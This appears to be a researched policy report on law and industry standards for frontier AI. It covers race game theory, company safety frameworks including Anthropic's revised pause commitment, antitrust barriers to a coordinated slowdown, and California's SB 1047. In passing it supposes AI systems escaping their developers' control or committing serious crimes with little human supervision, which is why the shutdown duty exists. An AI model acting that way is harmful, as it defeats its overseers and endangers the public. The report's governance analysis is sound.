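# Industry standards and law in governing the AI race, and why such rules have struggled politically

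## What a mixed legal framework is, and why competition makes one hard to build

A mixed legal framework for artificial intelligence (AI) combines rules that the industry writes for itself with duties that the law enforces. Governments began working towards such frameworks in 2023, soon after ChatGPT turned general-purpose AI into a mass product, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed such laws. The laws target a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that compete to build the most capable systems. They address very large harms, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

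### The basic terms

These laws cover frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes them as the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to make and can be used in many different applications. A court cannot easily measure "most capable", so legislators tend to apply the law to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). This number, called the training compute threshold, is a rough proxy for capability, since a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are often imperfect but consider them necessary, and they advise legislators to leave room for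 changing the number or even what it counts.

A safety framework is a document in which a company describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. An industry standard is a technical or management practice written down by companies or a standards body. It is binding only if a law or contract requires it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. In co-regulation, companies or standards bodies write the detailed rules, and a public authority requires and enforces them.

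Preemption, when federal law overrides state law, matters mainly in the United States. Congress could pass a national AI law that overrides California's or New York's, or it could forbid state AI laws without putting much in their place.

### From private policy to legal command

The rules a company follows can range from those it sets for itself to laws that tell it exactly what to do, and ordinary products fall all along that range. A supermarket that takes bread off the shelves a day before the date on the packet is following a private policy, which it can drop at any time without telling anyone. Paper makers in most countries cut their sheets to the A4 dimensions published by the International Organization for Standardization. No law requires this, but customers with A4 printers will buy little else.

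European Union law recognises a published toy standard, EN 71. A manufacturer that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities accept that its toys meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A manufacturer that prefers its own method has to prove the toy's safety in another way. The American ban on selling leaded petrol for ordinary cars, by contrast, is a direct legal command that does not rely on any company policy or industry standard.

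A safety framework that a developer can rewrite at will is voluntary. If a statute requires the developer to publish the framework and follow it, the arrangement is much closer to a mixed legal framework, even though the company still writes the text. Governments have started from different points between the two. Britain stayed near the voluntary end for years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a July 2022 policy paper that asked regulators to prefer guidance or voluntary measures, and to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government that took office two years later promised rules for the most advanced developers but had passed none when *From Turing to Tomorrow* was written.

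There is some evidence that legal backing makes an industry's own rules work better. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mention two American self-regulation programmes, Responsible Care in chemicals and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear programme has the better reputation. They suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. Two programmes are too few to settle the point, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had also frightened the nuclear operators.

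### The race as a two-company game

The usual argument is that AI companies need a law to make them careful because they are racing, even if careless AI is bad for everyone, including them. Suppose two companies are training rival models, and each must choose between a careful path, with long testing and a willingness to hold a model back, and a fast one. The numbers below stand for whatever the companies value, mostly profit. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

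| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 from care and 8 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 2 from care and 4 from speed. Speed gives A 2 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each if both were careful. This kind of collective-action problem is called a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even if A is certain that B will be careful, A still does better by racing.

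A law could change this outcome by penalizing the fast choice. Companies would then weigh the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 2.5. Against a careful rival, speed then yields 5.5 and care yields 6. Against a fast rival, speed yields 1.5 and care yields 2. Care is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the same is true for any expected penalty above 2. If the expected penalty is below 2, both companies still choose speed and the law only adds to their costs, so the size of actual fines matters. With the larger penalty, both companies choose care, so neither pays the fine and each gets 6, which is more than they got without the law.

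This depends on the law binding both A and B. If only A faces the penalty, A chooses care while B still prefers speed, so A gets 2 and B gets 8. A would get 4 with no law, so it has good reason to fight a law that binds it alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries in September 2026, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

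People inside the companies describe their position similarly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). They said that no single lab could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma described above.

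Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law stands in the way of a pause agreement between AI companies. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts ordinarily condemn a pact among competitors to limit output without considering any justification for it. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like such a pact. Worse, the terms that would make the promise credible, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Safety is an uncertain defence. An association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and lost. Some designs are less exposed than others (each company could contract separately with a common auditor, for instance), but the legal problem largely disappears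 only when a statute orders the pause, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Besides any fines it imposes, a statute can therefore give companies legal protection that no industry standard can provide by itself.

### The formal model

The two-company table simplifies an older and richer argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds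 losing.

Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this stands the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that fraction comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both set at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, which means an even chance of disaster. Five teams settle on one fifth, and disaster follows four times out of five. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe. The teams in this model lose everything in a disaster and know it, and they cut their precautions all the same.

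For the same two teams at full enmity, letting each see the other's capability raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks to stay in front. If that held for real companies, laws that force AI developers to disclose more might do harm. But the result probably does not carry over so simply, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. In that model, secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies release new systems frequently and watch each other closely, so the later model seems closer to their situation. Neither model directly tests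 a duty to publish safety measures, which differs from a duty to reveal capabilities.

### When safety pays

The least certain number in the table is the 8 for a company that races alone. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give several reasons why the real payoff may be lower. Customers avoid products they know are unsafe, failures damage a company's reputation, and courts award damages. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make failure expensive. Being first in AI may not be worth so much either, since latecomers can often learn from the leader's research.

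If the payoff to the lone fast company falls from 8 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does best by matching B. Care earns A more if B is careful (6 against 5), and speed earns A more if B is fast (4 against 2). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both companies careful or both fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If p is the probability A assigns to B being careful, A's expected payoff is 6p + 2(1 − p) from care and 5p + 4(1 − p) from speed, so A should be careful whenever p is above two thirds. A's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma speed was better whatever A expected. Askell and colleagues identify trust as one of five factors that favour cooperation, and the other four are changes to the payoffs.

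Law is also more effective in this game. An expected penalty of 1, which had no effect in the previous game, lowers how confident A must be that B will be careful from two thirds to one third. Even a law that covers only A can now make both companies careful. A penalty above 2 makes A careful, and B then chooses care too, because it gets 6 from care and only 5 from speed. Much of the argument over AI legislation is about which of these two games the companies are in, though it is rarely put in those terms.

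Recent theory suggests that whether companies race or hold back depends on how much of the danger falls on them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits is low. Racing and restraint are both possible at moderate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows the same pattern and gives specific thresholds. For companies that pick one course and stick to it, safe development becomes stable only when unsafe development has at least about a 52% chance of wiping out the winnings, and racing also remains stable until that chance reaches about 92%. The exact percentages depend on the payoffs in that game, where the prize for racing past a careful rival is large, but they suggest that companies must see a very high risk to themselves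 before self-interest restrains them as a law would.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that the company set out to show that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety in a "race to the top". Anthropic has done well commercially. Karpf (2026), who criticizes the plan to let the industry police itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says the company has had two profitable quarters in a row and is currently winning the AI race. But this does not show that customers were paying for safety rather than capability, and Amodei has concluded that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough without a slower pace. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote another of his essays, from November: "The only way to ensure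 universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Askell and colleagues also have doubts about the market, because buyers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a true catastrophe could do more damage than a company or its insurer could pay for. The assurance game therefore describes everyday failures fairly well, such as a chatbot giving a bank's customers wrong advice. The prisoner's dilemma seems more accurate for catastrophic risks, except to the extent that companies come to believe a catastrophe would ruin them too.

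### Two questions for the cases

The cases that follow bear on two questions. The first is whether a mix of standards and law can change what companies do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its work. In this model, a legal minimum no higher than what the firms would choose anyway does not change their investment, even with perfect enforcement. A statute that writes the industry's existing practice into law could likewise leave companies' behavior unchanged, though it might stop a company from abandoning the practice when a rival pulls ahead.

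Such laws have been hard to enact, even though, on the numbers in the first table, both companies should welcome a law that binds them both. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest developers were publicly asking for limits, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". In a post quoted by Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay their lobbyists to do the opposite.

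## Voluntary commitments and the companies' own safety policies

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House about how they would build and release AI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises carried no penalty for breaking them. The companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

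*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight commitments the companies signed. They promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behavior, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which let a thief run the whole model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments were to mark AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing products without taking on any obligations.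 The September text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association that publishes technical reports on safety practice. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Anthropic issued a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

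At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to write a safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Seoul text with eight other laws, bills and proposals, of which only Anthropic's suggested model for legislation is as undemanding. CSIS thinks the companies wanted room to decide for themselves rather than less safety, though these motives can be hard to tell apart in practice.

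### From a threshold to a release

In this kind of safety policy, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has any of them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how this works for biological weapons. The threshold is a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If testers find that a model has reached this threshold, or can't rule it out, Anthropic applies protections called ASL-3. Programs called classifiers screen users' questions and the model's answers, and block dangerous content. Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and uses further security measures to protect the model's weights from theft.

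Before the final decision on a release, Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report weighing the model's remaining danger against its benefits, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally see the report only after that decision. However, they must give their approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the risk.

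Testing has proved to be the weakest part of these policies. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that its models had crossed the threshold requiring them. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In February 2026, Anthropic had similar difficulty determining whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It concluded that the model could not, but conceded that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

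### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues measured compliance with the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, largely because the promises were vague, and settled those with the rest of the team.

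The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and no full marks.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outside reports of flaws. They did best on marking AI-made content, at 92%, but many earned those points because they make no audio or image models.

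A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and only one of the eight promises committed companies to publishing anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its security practices private, but five companies published something about how they protect their weights, so some disclosure was possible without compromising security.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which a firm would do anyway to sell them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other signatories 41%, but the promises fitted large developers better than companies that build few models of their own. The scores don't show whether any company did anything because of the promises.

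Some of the evidence about the later safety policies comes from the companies that wrote them. In a public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and addressed the lateness partly by extending the time between rounds from three months to six.

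Anthropic has since expanded the role of outside reviewers. Under its 2026 policy, it hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. In April 2026, it also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer.

### The promises that Anthropic loosened

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

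Anthropic made a smaller retreat in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insider working for a state, from stealing model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, went much further. Anthropic now lists the measures it will take whatever others do. It also recommends a stricter set for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show their models are safe and it has yet to match them. Anthropic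 therefore has no duty to wait when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation where both companies will go fast, according to the two-company table in the previous section.

Anthropic gives several reasons. Ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that a danger had arrived, and Washington had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company cited "heightened competition" as well.

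The person who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The post also concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had committed to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replying to the post on LessWrong said that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise as depending on other companies, and called the change "massive". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders now think such commitments are worthless from any company.

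Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, so it did not break a rule about revision. But a promise to be careful helps in a race mainly by convincing rivals that they can be careful too without falling behind, and few rivals will rely on a promise that a company can withdraw when competition gets harder. In version 3, Anthropic added promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals, which it expressly does not treat as hard commitments. In a later revision, the company notes that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom it already had before it adopted any policy.

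### What voluntary rules are good for

Being easy to revise is also the main attraction of voluntary rules. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and some of the changes fixed real faults, such as an unclear definition of how much a model must speed up AI progress before stricter measures apply. Governments move more slowly. California's SB 53, which made published safety frameworks binding, became law two years after Anthropic's first policy, by which time companies had already tried using such frameworks.

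Developers also know their own systems best. Anthropic says it built better classifiers for dangerous biology questions because it needed to meet its own ASL-3 standard. Wang and colleagues say that companies acting voluntarily can test different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and follow one approach across several countries.

The same freedom lets a company decline to sign, or sign and do little. It can also act in ways no outsider can check, while its public promise makes it look responsible. Adoption is therefore uneven, and the companies that most need restraint may commit to the least. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a gap would remain even if every company kept its word, because each policy covers only one developer's models. A trick for getting round one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any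 single company can respond through its own review.

In January 2026, a month before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, Amodei wrote in an essay that Lockwood quotes that the commercial race would make some of the risks harder and harder to focus on, and that "the only solution is legislation".

### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

As the previous section explained, antitrust law makes it legally dangerous for companies to agree to slow down together. Companies that make such an agreement and misjudge the law face years of litigation, in which private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to. A company may lawfully pause by itself, though none has much reason to. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to halt large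 training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

Much joint safety work is far less restrictive than such a pact. Companies can warn each other about a security flaw, or write a common test for dangerous abilities, and remain free to sell as much as before. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, still want a new statute so that fear of the law does not deter legitimate cooperation. Senators had already tried that year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

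In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which it would not have to join. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that the work need not wait for an exemption or a law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that he also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, who test models for danger. The two positions are compatible if Altman was referring to steps such as giving evaluators access, which each company can take on its own, and Amodei to an agreed limit on speed, which needs legal cover.

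Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less, as Huamani (2026) describes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They accept that any company may slow down alone, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. The case therefore depends on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. That looks hard to prove, but the suit shows that companies can be taken to court over publicly endorsing the same proposals.

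Politicians in the governing party responded coldly to the waiver. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption, which would allow them to coordinate a slowdown rather than only talk to each other. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the companies' request as a ruse in *How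 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Antitrust specialists were calmer but mostly opposed an exemption too. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed its own expert panel, and most respondents preferred guidance from the enforcement agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, while agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they show the range of expert opinion better than how common each view was. The Justice Department and the FTC had a good opportunity to issue such guidance because they were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt*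 (2026).

Several of the experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have submitted. Such a letter could reassure companies that want to share test results or agree on a common standard. It would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, and only Congress could remove that risk for companies that agree to slow down.

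## California's SB 1047, passed and vetoed in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks and let the state sue them over catastrophes. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. Both chambers of California's legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

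### What the final text required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation, and only the legislature could otherwise have changed them.

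In June 2024 the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed to fall under the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill would therefore have covered no model known to exist at the time.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from an AI system that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

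Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and write a safety and security protocol, a safety framework with legal force. The developer chose the protocol's contents, but they had to meet a duty of reasonable care, the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. They also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following them. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

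The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning it could stop training the model and shut down every copy under its control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded to their own machines.

The bill would also have applied to companies that rent out computing power and run a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. (At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.) These companies would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's work.

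From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would also have protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. This protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, as well as warnings about any dangerous AI model, including models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

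### One model, from plan to lawsuit

Under SB 1047, a company that decided in early 2026 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, name senior staff to enforce it and build a shutdown mechanism before training started. If the company rented the computing power, its supplier would have had to check who it was and what it planned to do.

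Once a company had trained a model, SB 1047 would have required it to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could have used the model only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. It could not have released the model or used it for other internal work, such as writing the company's own software. If the company did release the model, a senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days. If someone later stole the weights, the company would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

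Now suppose the company skipped the cyberattack tests in its protocol, and a criminal group follows the model's precise instructions to black out part of a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The attorney general sues, and the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care. It considers how good the company's protocol was, whether the company followed it, how rigorously the company investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors is conclusive. The comparison with other companies would have made industry practice part of the legal test. That would have made it easier to sue a developer that fell behind its competitors on safety, but it would also have helped a careless company whose rivals were careless too.

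The civil penalty could reach 10% of the computing cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $15 million and $45 million on a computing cost of $150 million. For a company that saw a one-in-four chance of paying the full first penalty, the expected cost would be $3.75 million, which is small compared with the value of launching early. Most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages, which the attorney general could also seek and which might reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

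If the company skipped the same tests and no harm resulted, it would owe no penalty unless it had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order it to comply.

### How the bill changed

Some amendments strengthened the bill. In June the Assembly's privacy committee made outside audits mandatory and abolished an exemption for developers who certified, before training, that a model would have no dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not honestly claim the exemption because they could not test a model before it existed. The committee agreed, and responded by applying the duties to every covered model. After open-source developers protested, it also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

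Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly on 23 July that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature adopted its amendments. It argued that AI safety was too young a science for the state to enforce particular precautions, and that the law should focus on making companies pay for actual catastrophes. Wiener made the large concessions on 15 August, when he accepted many of Anthropic's requests. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the sponsors' account of the changes.

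| Before the August amendments | Final text | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|
| A new regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Fewer powers, given to an existing agency under a nine-member board | Anthropic and others worried about bureaucracy |
| Civil penalties even if no harm followed | Penalties for developers only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic had objected to the old standard |
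| Certificates signed under penalty of perjury | Signed statements, with no new criminal liability | Anthropic |
| Uniform public prices for computing and model access | Removed | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies |
| Fine-tuning threshold counted in operations alone | A permanent $10 million minimum as well | Anthropic and open-source developers |

The most important change removed the main penalty for developers who were careless but caused no harm. The public gained from a requirement that developers publish their protocols, which the earlier text would have had them file with the new regulator. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, since the bill kept the customer checks for computing companies and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had asked to extend to 15 days.

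The amendments won over Anthropic, which had been hesitant. Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). It still worried that the new audit rules would let the state dictate precautions indirectly. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter of the same date. Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), thought the changes "more about optics than substance" and useless to universities and open-source developers. Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to needless burdens until very late.

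The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), with two Republicans in favour and seven Democrats against. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day, so the bill had more opponents there after the concessions than before. Its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

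### Who stood where

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, but had also signed the 2023 pause letter. Meta said it shared Wiener's goals but feared the bill would harm open-source models, including its own Llama series. Venture investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator, opposed the bill largely because they expected the costs to reach young companies.

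Academics were split over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, argued that it would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024). Former OpenAI employees disagreed with their old employer and warned the governor in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that companies racing to build general AI might create systems capable of critical harm.

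The most damaging opposition may have come from Wiener's own party. On the day of the August amendments, before the Assembly had voted, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred film and television figures urged Newsom to sign it. Actors had recently gone on strike partly over AI, although SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes and gave them no protection at work.

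### The main objections

The hardest objection to answer concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The House Science Committee (2024) published a letter in which Lofgren, its senior Democrat, argued that small companies rely on models that big ones give away, and that developers would stop giving models away if they were liable for what others did with them. She also feared that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its maker could switch off. That fear was already out of date, since the June amendments had exempted copies outside the developer's control. A business that uses a closed model over the internet runs the risk of losing access with or without a law.

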